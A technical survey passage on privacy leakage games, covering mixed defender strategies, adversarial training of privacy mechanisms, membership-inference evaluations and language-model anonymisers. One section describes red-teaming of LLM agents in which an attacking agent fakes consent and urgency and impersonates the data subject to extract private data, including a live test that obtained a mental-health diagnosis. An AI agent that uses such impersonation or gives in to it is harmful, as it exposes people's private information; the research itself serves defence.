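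The guarantee requires bounded slopes. Every gain function with finitely many actions meets this condition, but Shannon entropy does not, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. For finite gain functions, a linear program can also solve the problem exactly, but Alvim and colleagues found the subgradient method significantly more efficient in their experiments.

The algorithm returns the defender's strategy and the value of the game, but not the attacker's equilibrium strategy. The best reply in step 2 is a single action, and an attacker who always played it would be predictable. Finding the attacker's strategy requires solving the attacker's problem, which is to maximise the payoff that remains after the defender's best reply.

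### Hiding a sender in a crowd

Alvim and colleagues apply the method to Crowds, an anonymous messaging protocol. The sender passes a message to a random neighbour. Each device that receives it flips a biased coin to decide whether to pass it to another random neighbour or deliver it to the outside network. The device that delivers the message is probably not the sender.

One example has 30 devices in a square kilometre, each able to reach others within 250 metres. The attacker adds a corrupted device at one of nine locations, where it sees which devices pass it messages. The defender adds a device at one of the same locations, and this device immediately delivers every message it receives. The payoff is the attacker's chance of identifying the sender. It ranges from 5.46 to 9.50 per cent depending on the two locations, compared with 3.3 per cent for a blind guess.

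The defender's best fixed choice is location 1, which limits the attacker's success rate to 9.32 per cent. The computed mixture limits it to 8.76 per cent by choosing location 1 about 35 per cent of the time, location 7 about 36 per cent, and each of the others between 3 and 11 per cent. The attacker's best reply to this mixture is to use location 1 every time. That reply is not part of an equilibrium, because the defender could then also choose location 1 every time and reduce the success rate to 7.38 per cent.

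Alvim and colleagues say the defender puts weight on the other seven locations to keep the attacker uncertain. But their table of outcomes contains a better strategy. Choosing location 1 with probability 0.46 and location 7 with probability 0.54 limits the attacker to about 8.52 per cent, even if the attacker learns the choice before guessing. The published mixture is therefore only approximate, probably because the payoffs differ by only a few percentage points, which makes the slopes nearly equal and the steps tiny. The 8.76 per cent figure is also the plain average of the table's entries for location 1 under that mixture, so hiding the choice added nothing measurable, as in the two-millionaires game.

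### Checking a password in random order

Hiding the choice matters more in the 2018 paper's main case study. A simple password checker compares an attempt with the real password one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so its running time reveals how many leading bits were right. A constant-time checker avoids this leak by always comparing every bit, but it is slow. For a random password of $n$ bits, the simple checker needs an average of $2(1-2^{-n})$ comparisons, always fewer than two, while the constant-time checker needs $n$.

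The defender can keep the speed and reduce the leak by checking the bits in a random, hidden order. In one three-bit example, some passwords are much more likely than others, and an attacker can guess the password with probability 0.44 before making any attempts. With a known order, one attempt raises this to between 0.49 and 0.93, depending on the order and the attempt. With a uniformly random hidden order, it is at most 0.66. With the constant-time checker it is only 0.44, so the random order is a compromise between privacy and speed.

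If all eight passwords are equally likely, the random order is a compromise between privacy and speed. After one attempt, the attacker guesses the password half the time against a known order, a third of the time against a uniformly random one and a quarter of the time against the constant-time checker. Choosing uniformly among the orders is optimal whenever all passwords of a given length are equally likely. Suppose instead that the attacker knows the first of three bits is 0 and considers the remaining four passwords equally likely. A uniform choice among the six orders then gives a success rate of 0.583. The defender can reduce it to 0.5625 by choosing equally among the four orders that don't check the known bit second. The defender wants to keep the attacker uncertain about the password, and making the order as unpredictable as possible is not always the best way to do that.

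### Games with epsilon as the payoff

The 2022 paper by Alvim and colleagues extends the framework to games in which the payoff is the channel's epsilon. Epsilon depends on the largest ratio between two probabilities in a column, so mixing can have different effects in these games.

A hidden mixture's epsilon never exceeds that of its worst component, because the ratio of two sums lies between the smallest and largest of the separate ratios. It can, however, exceed the average of the components' epsilons. Alvim and colleagues call such a payoff quasi-convex. In their example, a high-leakage mechanism outputs $y_0$ with probability 0.90 for one secret and 0.10 for the other, and a low-leakage mechanism does so with probabilities 0.01 and 0.03.

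| How often the strong leaker runs | Probabilities of $y_0$ | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90, 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Never | 0.01, 0.03 | 1.10 |
| Half the time | 0.455, 0.065 | 1.95 |
| 1 time in 41 | 0.032, 0.032 | 0 |

The half-and-half mixture has an epsilon of 1.95, higher than its components' average of 1.65. The weak leaker rarely outputs $y_0$, so adding it shrinks both probabilities of $y_0$ without changing their ratio much. In the last row, the two mechanisms have opposite biases that cancel exactly, as with the two oracles.

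The full game gives the attacker two actions. If the attacker plays 0, the defender's action 0 runs the strong leaker and action 1 runs the weak one, and if the attacker plays 1, the roles are reversed. A mixture that cancels perfectly against one attacker action is then nearly as bad as the strong leaker against the other. By symmetry, the defender's best mixture is half and half, with an epsilon of ln 7, or 1.95, compared with 2.20 for either fixed action. (The paper gives a probability of 0.14 for the defender's first action, which does not fit the mechanisms it lists.)

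Epsilon ignores how often an output occurs, so any attacker mixture that gives every action a nonzero chance is optimal. If the attacker can see the defender's choice, the defender gains nothing by randomising. The epsilon of a visible mixture is the largest epsilon among its mechanisms, so the defender's best strategy is a single action.

To find the best hidden mixture, the defender has to minimise the largest of many ratios, each with a numerator and denominator linear in $\delta$. The algorithm solves a sequence of linear programs. Each one finds a mixture that minimises the largest value of "numerator minus $\lambda$ times denominator", where $\lambda$ is the largest ratio under the current mixture. If this minimum is negative, the new mixture brings every ratio below $\lambda$, and the algorithm repeats with the new largest ratio. If it is zero, the current mixture is optimal.

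In the small game, the uniform starting mixture gives $\lambda=7$. If the defender plays action 0 with probability $p$, the expression for output $y_0$ is $0.4p-0.2$ against one attacker action and $0.2-0.4p$ against the other. They cannot both be negative, so the algorithm stops immediately.

### Criminal records

Alvim and colleagues test this method on data about people in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS risk-assessment tool had scored. ProPublica had used the data to examine the tool's accuracy and bias. In the game, a person is willing to tell researchers their ethnicity, gender, language and marital status, but wants to hide which of four categories their case falls into, such as "pretrial" or "probation". The four attributes are statistically related to this secret.

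The defender randomises all four attributes before handing them to a data curator. Each of the defender's four actions adds heavy noise to one attribute (randomised response with an epsilon of 0.1) and light noise to the other three (an epsilon of 2). The attacker may ask the curator for one attribute. The payoff is the epsilon of the resulting channel from the secret to that attribute.

| Attribute the attacker requests | Epsilon with light noise | Epsilon with heavy noise | How often the defender adds heavy noise |
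|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.599 | 0.040 | 57.1% |
| Gender | 0.402 | 0.015 | 1.8% |
| Language | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Marital status | 0.731 | 0.024 | 41.0% |

The last column shows the optimal hidden mixture, which has an epsilon of 0.389. Language never needs heavy noise, because it reveals so little even with light noise. Gender needs heavy noise only occasionally, because its epsilon with light noise is just above the value of the game.

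If the attacker can see which action the defender chose, the defender does best by always protecting marital status. The attacker then asks for ethnicity, and epsilon is 0.599. The optimal mixture for a hidden choice usually protects ethnicity, so if the attacker learned the action, they could ask for marital status, and epsilon would be worse, at 0.731. A defender who isn't sure of keeping the choice hidden may therefore prefer the fixed action.

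The figures also depend on the rule that the attacker can ask for only one attribute. Alvim and colleagues adopt this rule because all four attributes together could reveal too much.

### Who sees what, and when

Seeing the opponent's action before moving helps either player choose a reply. Seeing the defender's action also helps the attacker interpret the output once it appears. The 2018 paper by Alvim and colleagues combines these possibilities into six games and compares their values. One of them, in which the defender acts first but the attacker never sees the action, is equivalent to a game with simultaneous moves and a hidden choice. The other five appear below, with the values of the three small games.

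| What the players see | Two millionaires | Binary sum | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees the defender's action before acting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither sees the other's action before acting, and the attacker learns the defender's action before guessing | 3/4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Neither sees the other's action before acting, and the defender's action stays hidden | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/7 |
| Defender sees the attacker's action before acting, and the attacker learns the defender's action before guessing | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
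| Defender sees the attacker's action before acting, and the defender's action stays hidden | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the two-millionaires game, only what each player knows before acting matters. If Don sees Alex's report first, he can run the program that always gives the same answer, and she can only guess blindly. If Alex sees Don's program first, she can choose the report that exposes him. In the binary-sum game, only what the attacker knows when guessing matters. The outcome of the third game depends on both kinds of information.

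Alvim and colleagues prove that the value in the top row is always at least as high as in the second, the second at least as high as the third and fourth, and both of those at least as high as the bottom row. This holds for every prior and every vulnerability measure of the kind used here. The third and fourth rows have no fixed order. Seeing the attacker's move helps Don more than hiding his own in the two-millionaires game, but the reverse is true in the binary-sum game.

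A defender can sometimes influence whether its random choice stays hidden. If it chooses between two programs that take noticeably different times to run, the attacker can tell which one produced the output, and the defender loses the benefit of hiding the choice.

A defender who sees the attacker's action before moving may still need to randomise. If the attacker can see the defender's choice, the defender can pick a single best reply, but if that choice is hidden, the best reply may be a mixture. In the third game, if the attacker sends 0, the defender runs Program 0, whose output is then constant. If the attacker sends 1, the defender runs Program 0 a quarter of the time and Program 1 the rest. The output then equals the secret exactly half the time, so the attacker learns nothing.

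The defender could draw the program after seeing the attacker's bit, or draw a plan in advance that assigns a program to each possible bit. Ordinary game theory treats the two methods as equivalent. The 2018 paper argues that this equivalence fails when the choice is hidden, and reports that plans drawn in advance cannot bring the third game's value below 4/7. But a defender can also reach 1/2 with such plans, by choosing "always run Program 0" with probability 1/4 and "run the program whose number matches the attacker's bit" with probability 3/4. More generally, a defender can reproduce any method of drawing later by drawing one program for each possible input in advance. For each input, the attacker then faces the same hidden mixture as it would if the defender drew later.

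### What it costs to commit first

In a zero-sum game, committing first doesn't hurt a player who announces only the probabilities of their actions. This rule doesn't apply to the top row of the table, where the attacker sees the action that the defender drew.

Alex still succeeds 3/4 of the time if Don tells her that he will flip a fair coin to choose the program, or if she tells him that she will flip one to choose her report. Either of them would lose 1/4 by revealing how the coin fell. In leakage games with a hidden choice, publishing the defender's probabilities gives nothing more away, because the attacker is already assumed to know them and uses them to interpret the output.

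A leader who can commit only to a fixed action also loses, because Alex always succeeds if she can predict Don's program. The result also requires the payoffs to sum to zero, so it does not automatically hold for players with costs or aims of their own.

An opponent may learn a little about a random draw without seeing it in full. *Adversarial Leakage in Games* (Alon, Emek and colleagues, 2010) studies this case in ordinary zero-sum games where the decision-maker either wins or loses. The opponent sees the decision-maker's probabilities, then gets the answers to a few yes/no questions about the action drawn.

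A one-bit answer can reduce a winning probability of $q$ to at most $q^2$. The opponent has a move that limits the decision-maker's winning probability to $q$, and this move fails against some of the decision-maker's actions. If the decision-maker could use only those actions, the opponent would have another move that limits the winning probability to $q$. One bit is enough to tell the opponent which of the two moves to use. Each further bit squares the bound again, so a winning probability of 0.9 falls to at most 0.81 after one bit, 0.66 after two and 0.43 after three. The loss is small if the initial probability is close to 1. At 0.99, the usual optimal strategy still wins with probability at least 0.98 after one bit and 0.96 after two.

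A strategy that is best when the random choice stays hidden can do poorly if part of that choice leaks. In one example from Alon and colleagues, the only optimal strategy without a leak is to flip a fair coin between two actions, which wins half the time. One leaked bit is enough to reveal which action the coin chose, and the decision-maker then always loses. Choosing uniformly at random among seven other actions wins only 3/7 of the time without a leak, but still wins at least 1/7 of the time when one bit leaks. Alon and colleagues show how to compute the best strategy efficiently for any fixed number of leaked bits. When that number can grow, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

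Once part of the draw can leak, announcing the probabilities is no longer harmless, because an opponent who knows them can choose the most damaging questions. Alon and colleagues construct large games in which several leaked bits barely affect the outcome if the opponent must choose the questions before seeing the probabilities. If the opponent can choose them afterwards, each leaked bit squares the decision-maker's chance of winning.

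## Can the equilibrium be learned by training an attacker and a defender against each other?

The linear programs and iterative algorithms described so far store the mechanism as a table with a row for every possible input. This works for a map with 30 regions. A small colour image, 32 pixels square, has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so a table for such images would need about $10^{7398}$ rows. Tables for text or the parameters of a trained model would also be too large. The defender also rarely knows the prior and usually has only a sample of records.

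Researchers therefore replace the table with a neural network that turns an input into a release, and replace the prior with averages over the sample. They also cannot compute the attacker's best guess for every possible output, so they train a second network to make the guesses. The two networks are trained in alternation, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones.

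### One objective and one round of training

Let $\theta$ stand for the defender's network weights and $\phi$ for the attacker's. $G(\theta,\phi)$ is the attacker's average gain on the sample. $L(\theta)$ is the defender's loss of usefulness, such as a classifier's error or the distortion of an image, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of privacy. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\big[L(\theta)+\lambda\,G(\theta,\phi)\big].$$

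The attacker's weights do not appear in $L$, so an attacker who maximises the whole expression also maximises $G$. The game is therefore zero-sum, but the payoff is now the defender's total loss instead of leakage alone. One round of training has three steps.

1. Draw a batch of records and pass them through the current mechanism.
2. Hold the defender fixed and adjust the attacker's weights in the direction that raises $G$, usually several times.
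3. Hold the attacker fixed and adjust the defender's weights once, in the direction that lowers $L+\lambda G$.

The attacker takes more steps because the defender learns little from an opponent that has not caught up with the latest mechanism.

Training on the coin-flip survey can be worked out by hand. The defender's only parameter is the probability $p$ of a truthful report, and the attacker's is the probability $q$ that they assign to a report being true. With logarithmic scoring, the attacker's expected gain is $p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope in $p$ is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, and a fully trained attacker sets $q=p$. At $p=3/4$ the slope is 1.10, so a defender who lowers $p$ by 0.1 times the slope reaches $p=0.64$. If the attacker retrains fully after each step, the next rounds bring $p$ to 0.58, 0.55 and 0.53, approaching 1/2, where the reports are pure noise. If each false report also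 adds $\ln 3$ to the defender's loss, the two slopes cancel at $p=3/4$ and $p$ stays there.

### A check against a known optimum

Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other on problems simple enough to solve by other means. Each record has a public part, which the defender wants to publish, and a related private yes/no attribute. The defender alters the public part within a cap on average distortion, and the attacker tries to infer the private attribute. The defender's payoff is the attacker's loss and the cap restricts only the defender, so the game is zero-sum. A penalty that grows during training enforces the cap.

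The researchers wanted protection against an attacker who makes the single best guess. That guess changes abruptly and provides no useful gradient for training the networks, so the researchers trained with logarithmic loss and used the best-guess attacker only to score the finished mechanisms.

In the first test, the public part was also a yes/no value, and the attacker's success against the learned mechanisms was within about 3 percentage points of the optimum. In the second, the public part was a number. In the simplest version, it clustered around −3 for people with one value of the private attribute and around 3 for people with the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The defender could shift each group and add Gaussian noise. With equal groups and a cap of 4 on the average squared distortion, the attacker's best guess was right 81.7 per cent of the time against the learned mechanism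 and 81.4 per cent against the optimal one. At a cap of 9, the learned mechanism shifted each group by 3, centring both at zero, so the attacker could do no better than guess at random.

The largest gap in the second test, about 6 points, occurred when three-quarters of the people were in one group and the cap was 3. The learned mechanism shifted the groups less and added more noise than the one learned under a tighter cap of 2, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. The benchmark covers only mechanisms that shift the data and add Gaussian noise, because finding the best noise without restricting its shape is intractable.

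### Why training can settle in the wrong place, or not settle

Leakage is convex in the mechanism's table of probabilities, but not necessarily in a network's parameters. Averaging the parameters of two mechanisms can produce a mechanism that leaks more than either.

Huang and colleagues show that their Gaussian problem is not convex even when the defender chooses only one shift and one noise level. For example, one mechanism might move the groups from −3 and 3 to −1 and 1 without adding noise. Another might leave them in place and add noise with a standard deviation of 2.83, which raises each group's standard deviation from 1 to 3. Both leave the groups' centres two standard deviations apart, so the attacker's best guess is right 84.1 per cent of the time. Averaging the parameters moves the groups to −2 and 2 and adds noise of 1.41, which leaves the centres 2.31 standard deviations apart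 and makes the best guess right 87.6 per cent of the time.

A defender that only takes steps that reduce its loss can get stuck at one solution when a better one exists. The minimax theorem does not apply to the networks' weights, so an equilibrium may not exist and the outcome can depend on who moves first. Privacy requires the attacker to move last, but training that alternates small steps does not clearly follow either order.

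Training can also circle an equilibrium without reaching it. In the truth-or-lie game, suppose the players start at $p=3/4$ and $q=1/2$ and adjust their probabilities at the same time, each by 0.1 times the slope of the attacker's success rate. They circle the equilibrium about once every 32 rounds, and their distance from it grows by about 2 per cent each round.

If the attacker reaches a best reply before each defender step, the circling stops, but the attacker's reply still flips whenever $p$ crosses 1/2. The defender moves $p$ from 0.75 to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, then alternates between 0.55 and 0.45 until the steps shrink. Huang and colleagues give the attacker several passes through the data for each pass by the defender, partly to help training converge.

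### Hiding who was in the training data

*Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) applies min-max training to membership inference. The defender is a classifier that tries to label records correctly without revealing which ones it trained on. The attacker sees a record, its true label and the classifier's prediction, and outputs a probability $h$ that the record was in the training set. The attacker's gain is the average of $\ln h$ over members and $\ln(1-h)$ over a separate reference set. The classifier minimises its prediction error plus $\lambda$ times this gain. The Bayes-Nash generative defence, which allows for attackers with their own priorities, uses the same kind of alternating training.

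The objective is zero-sum in the same sense as the general one above, but the published algorithm departs from it slightly. The classifier's update lowers the attacker's score on members but leaves out the reference records, which also affect the attacker's gain.

The best attack on a fixed classifier compares how common a prediction is among members, $p_f$, and among everyone else, $p'_f$:

$$h^*=\frac{p_f}{p_f+p'_f}.$$

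If the two distributions are identical, $h^*$ is always 1/2 and the attacker can only guess. Nasr and colleagues use results about GANs to argue that training converges to this point. Those results assume that the networks have enough capacity, that the attacker reaches its optimum at every step, and that updates change the distribution of outputs directly, whereas in practice they change a network's weights.

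The experiments seemed to support the theory. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, the attacker's accuracy fell from 67.6 to 51.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from blind guessing. The classifier's accuracy on new records fell from 80.1 to 76.5 per cent. The reference set had to be large, because the attacker's accuracy was still 59.2 per cent when the set held only 1,000 records.

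However, the published accuracies imply that a stronger attack existed. Without any training, an attacker can guess that a record is a member whenever the classifier labels it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this rule has an accuracy of (training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy)/2. The table gives this accuracy for the four defended models.

| Defended model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Trained attacker | Rule: "correct label means member" |
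|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 (shopping) | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 55.0% | 47.5% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR100 (images), AlexNet | 66.3% | 43.6% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR100 (images), DenseNet | 80.3% | 67.6% | 51.0% | 56.4% |

The trained attacker was weak even without the defence. The undefended AlexNet model labelled 99 per cent of its training images correctly but only 44.7 per cent of new ones, so an attacker who guessed that an image came from the training set exactly when the model labelled it correctly would be right 77 per cent of the time. The trained attacker was right 53.2 per cent of the time.

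The scoring may explain part of the difference. Nasr and colleagues report the average probability that the attacker assigns to the right answer, which can be much lower than the share of correct guesses. In the coin-flip survey, an attacker who states the posterior scores 62.5 per cent by that measure, although their best guess is right 75 per cent of the time.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, tested this rule and others that compare the classifier's confidence or uncertainty with a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each class using a shadow model, which an attacker trains to imitate the target. The best of these attacks was right 59.5 per cent of the time on the defended Purchase100 model and 58.6 per cent on Texas100.

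Song and Mittal also trained classifiers without the defence, stopping early when their test accuracy was similar to the defended models'. The best attacks on these classifiers reached 59.2 and 59.5 per cent, so the min-max game gave little or no more privacy than early stopping.

They found a larger gap for MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a finished classifier's predictions until a trained attacker puts the probability of membership at exactly 50 per cent. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so the attack based on correct labels works as well as before. Simple attacks succeeded 69.1 and 74.2 per cent of the time on two datasets where the original evaluation had reported about 50 per cent.

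### A trained attack gives only a lower bound

For any mechanism $C$ and any attack $h$,

$$G(C,h)\;\le\;\max_{h'}G(C,h').$$

A trained attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, so when it fails, the mechanism may be private or the attack may be poor. This error also affects training, because the defender is rewarded for confusing one particular attacker. The linear programs for location privacy avoid this problem because their constraints cover every possible guess. Differential privacy gives an upper bound on leakage, since epsilon limits every attack, but the gap between the two bounds can be wide.

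The lower bound is sometimes tight. In Huang and colleagues' tests with Gaussian data, the trained attacker's accuracy was always within 1.6 points of the best possible. The defender in those tests released a single number, which makes the best attack easy to learn.

For harder cases, Song and Mittal recommend that evaluators let the attacker move last, as in a leader-follower game. This attacker knows the defence, trains shadow models with it, and uses them to design the attack. MemGuard's evaluation included no such attacker, since four of its six attacks ignored the defence and the other two did not use the exact algorithm that generated the noise.

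Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five other defences that lack formal guarantees. Earlier evaluations had understated their leakage by an order of magnitude, partly because they used weak attacks and partly because they averaged over the whole dataset. To show the effect of averaging, the researchers used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and allowed the attacker one false alarm per 1,000 non-members. The attack identified 4 per cent of members across the whole dataset, but it detected the most exposed image's membership 99.9 per cent of the time.

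Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues recommend planting a few hundred records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, such as images with wrong labels, and measuring the attack on those records alone. This takes 64 models. By this test, none of the five defences protected the planted records as well as DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on a training step and adds noise. The researchers had tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, which made its epsilon too large to give a meaningful upper bound on leakage. The lower bound depends on the skill of the attacker, so neither bound settles how private such a model is.

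Choosing the attack remains difficult. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) finds that an attack's success depends heavily on the metric and on assumptions about what the attacker can do.

### Language models as attackers and defenders

Language models can infer a writer's age or occupation from ordinary text, so researchers now use them as the attacker when they train a defence. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) trains a small model to rewrite text to hide eight attributes, such as income and location. The attacker is a frozen copy of the same model from earlier in training, so it never adapts. The reward favours hiding attributes and preserving meaning. The game is not zero-sum, because the reward falls whenever the attacker makes a confident guess, even a wrong one.

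Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also tried a reward closer to the zero-sum form, which penalised only correct guesses. The rewriter learned to keep a revealing cue and reword it just enough to mislead the small attacker. On a set of difficult texts, a stronger attacker, the language model GLM-5, correctly inferred 78.1 per cent of the attributes from the originals, 43.0 per cent when the reward penalised only correct guesses, and 37.7 per cent when it penalised every confident guess. Penalising only correct guesses also gave a higher usefulness score, so part of the gap between the two rewards reflects a different balance between privacy and usefulness. Penalising only correct guesses makes sense against the best attacker, but against a weak one it rewards the defender for the attacker's mistakes.

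Two other anonymisers rely on language-model attackers. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the rewriting model receives the attacker's step-by-step reasoning and the words that revealed the attribute. The method in *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) learns the rewriter's instructions, instead of its weights, for each kind of text.

*Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker as well. The user wants help from a powerful outside model without revealing the question. A small local model turns the question into generic sub-queries, sends them to the outside model, and combines the replies into an answer. Another copy of the small model acts as the attacker and tries to reconstruct the question from the sub-queries.

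In each round, the local model writes several groups of sub-queries for a question. The attacker trains on them and then scores each group. A group's reward is

$$\alpha\times\text{answer quality}-\beta\times\text{similarity of the reconstructed question to the real one},$$

and the local model learns to prefer the group with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. Answer quality does not depend on the attacker, so the game would be zero-sum if the attacker maximised the same similarity score. The attacker instead learns to predict the question's wording, so the two payoffs are close but not identical.

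To test the result, Yao and colleagues asked an attacker to pick the passage behind each question from a list that included decoys. The table shows the effect of each part of the reward on biomedical questions. The answer score measures overlap with a reference answer. The local model alone scored 12.6, and the outside model scored 19.2 when given the full question.

| Reward during training | Answer score (ROUGE-L) | True passage in the attacker's top three |
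|---|---|---|
| Quality and leakage | 16.4 | 36.1% |
| Quality only | 17.1 | 40.3% |
| Leakage only | 14.5 | 33.2% |

The full framework gave better answers than four earlier methods and leaked slightly less. The attacker ranked the true passage first 18.4 per cent of the time with the full framework and 19.3 to 21.5 per cent with the other methods. Human experts given the same kind of ranking task chose the true passage first 21.7 per cent of the time, so the automated attacker understated the leakage.

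The attacker used in training was also weaker than the outside models that received the sub-queries. In the published example, the user asks about the Wnt signalling pathway in cartilage cells. One sub-query is a general question about how a molecule that binds to a receptor can stop proteins from breaking down, and the outside model's reply gives Wnt as an example.

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, improve the written instructions of two AI agents in turn, without changing the models' weights. One agent holds somebody's private information, and the other tries to obtain it by email or message. After each set of simulated conversations, a language model studies the transcripts and rewrites one side's instructions. The score, called leak velocity, is 100 per cent if everything leaks in the holder's first action, 37 per cent if in the second,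 10 per cent if in the fifth and zero if nothing leaks.

The attacker's search raises this score and the defender's lowers it, so the objective is zero-sum. Zhang and Yang evaluate helpfulness separately, so the defender gains nothing in this score by sharing information. The score also rewards delay, since a defence that leaks the secret only at the fifth action still scores well.

| Latest change | Leak velocity |
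|---|---|
| Starting instructions | 3.4% |
| Attacker invents consent and urgency | 76.0% |
| Defender asks the person concerned to confirm | 2.5% |
| Attacker impersonates that person | 42.2% |
| Defender verifies the sender's identity at each step | 7.1% |

If each search had found the best possible reply, the value of the game would lie between the last two figures, as it did in the yes/no game. But the searches are not exact, so neither figure is a true bound. Zhang and Yang struggled to find a third attack that increased the leak. The defence may be close to optimal, or the search may have been too small. In their tests, searches with fewer parallel threads or a weaker model rewriting the instructions found weaker attacks.

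The quality of the attacker also affected the defence. When a smaller model played the attacker during the search, the resulting defence had a leak velocity of 20.7 per cent against the impersonation attack, compared with 7.1 per cent for the defence in the table. Defences did not always transfer between models. When a smaller model followed the final instructions, the leak velocity was 16.1 per cent.

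They transferred better to new situations. In 100 other scenarios, adapted impersonation attacks reached 32.4 per cent against the first improved defence and 4.9 per cent against the second. Zhang and Yang also tried impersonation outside the simulation, on a browser agent with a live email account, and obtained a mental-health diagnosis in three of five attempts.

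## When do costs and differing aims break the zero-sum assumption?

In the games so far, the attacker wants only leakage. A real attacker also pays for computing time and staff, and a defence can blur the output and be expensive to run. In their paper on federated learning, Zhang and colleagues object that the zero-sum game of Wu, Peng and Niu, in which leakage is the whole payoff, leaves out the attacker's cost, the quality of the trained model and the cost of protection. They also object that the players in that game know their payoffs exactly.

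### A game with costs on both sides

In federated learning, each client trains on its own data and sends the server only an update to the shared model, such as a gradient. The server in this game follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct the data behind each update. It guesses the data, computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent. The server chooses the number of rounds $T$ it spends on this, and client $k$ chooses its protection $\Delta_k$, the distance between its true gradient and the one it sends.

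If $s$ is the client's real data, $s_t$ is the reconstruction at round $t$ and $D$ is the largest possible distance between them, the leakage is

$$V_k = 1-\frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t-s\rVert ,$$

or zero if the server does not attack. This formula averages over all rounds, so poor early guesses reduce the leakage even though a real attacker could discard them.

The payoffs of client $k$ and of the server, with $K$ clients, are

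$$U_k=\eta_m M_k(\Delta)-\eta_p V_k(\Delta_k,T)-\eta_c\,C(\Delta_k),\qquad U_a=\eta'_p\sum_k V_k(\Delta_k,T)-\eta'_c\,K\,E(T).$$

Here $M_k$ is the quality of the shared model, which depends on every client's protection. $C$ is the cost of protection, $E$ is the cost of the attack, and the weights $\eta$ measure how much each side cares about each item. With one client and weight only on leakage, the game is zero-sum again.

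Neither side can calculate these payoffs in advance, so the model includes an "oracle", such as a theoretical analysis or an industry standard, that supplies upper and lower bounds on them. Each player then maximises the lower bound on its own payoff. The client therefore plans for the highest leakage the bounds allow and the server for the lowest, so the two no longer use the same value for leakage.

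### When does the attacker stay away?

Zhang and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the server does not attack. Without an attack, protection only adds expense and lowers model quality for the client, so the client's best response is to send the true gradient. Such an equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the server would lose money by attacking an unprotected client. Heavy protection cannot sustain it, because the client would drop the protection once the server stopped attacking.

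In one of the paper's illustrations, the server's payoff is negative when protection is heavy, and Zhang and colleagues call the result an equilibrium without attacks. They overlook that this outcome requires the client to commit to the protection before the server decides.

The formal condition uses the lower bound on leakage, which is $1-(c_b\Delta+c_bc_2T^{p-1})/D$. The constants $c_b$, $c_2$ and $p$ describe how gradients relate to data and how fast the reconstruction improves. More rounds shrink the second error term but not the first, which comes from the client's protection. The attack cost is $E(T)=1-T^{-y}$, where $y$ sets how fast the cost rises. The published condition for an equilibrium without attacks is equivalent to

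$$\eta'_p\Big(1-\frac{c_bc_2}{D}\hat T^{\,p-1}\Big)-\eta'_c\big(1-\hat T^{-y}\big)<0,\qquad \hat T=\Big(\frac{y\,\eta'_c D}{\eta'_p c_bc_2(1-p)}\Big)^{\frac{1}{p+y-1}}.$$

The left side is the server's payoff from attacking an unprotected client for $\hat T$ rounds. Under the theorem's assumptions, $\hat T$ is less than one and is the least profitable number of rounds, although the proof treats it as the most profitable. For example, with $p=1/2$ and $y=1$, as in the paper's illustrations, weights of 0.9 on leakage and 0.1 on cost, and $c_bc_2/D=0.3$, the server's payoff is 0.63 after one round, 0.69 after four and 0.77 after 100. The formula uses 0.55 rounds, which gives a payoff of 0.62.

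The cost function also means that the server never loses by attacking for one round, since $E(1)=0$ and leakage is never negative. The general argument still holds, but the model can have an equilibrium in which attacking is strictly worse than not attacking only if it includes a cost for starting an attack.

### Costs that leave the equilibrium unchanged

Zero-sum methods can still apply to a game with costs. Let $L(d,a)$ be the leakage when the defender plays $d$ and the attacker plays $a$, and let $u(d)$ and $c(a)$ be their respective costs. The defender minimises $L(d,a)+u(d)$, and the attacker maximises $L(d,a)-c(a)$.

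Now subtract $c(a)$ from the defender's loss. The defender does not choose $a$, so this changes every option by the same amount and leaves the ranking of defences as it was. Add $u(d)$ to the attacker's gain, which leaves the attacker's ranking unchanged for the same reason. Both players now have the same payoff,

$$Z(d,a)=L(d,a)+u(d)-c(a),$$

which the defender minimises and the attacker maximises. The best responses are the same as before, so when the players move simultaneously, the equilibria are the same too. This also holds for mixed strategies, because the average of $c$ depends only on the attacker's probabilities and the average of $u$ only on the defender's. If the defender loses £5 for every £1 of the attacker's gain, dividing the defender's payoff by five first makes the argument work.

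Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent when each player's payoff differences between strategies are the same in both. They prove that any game splits uniquely into a zero-sum game, a game of identical interests, and a game strategically equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a game of identical interests. In a privacy game where each extra cost depends only on the move of the player who bears it, the identical-interests part is zero.

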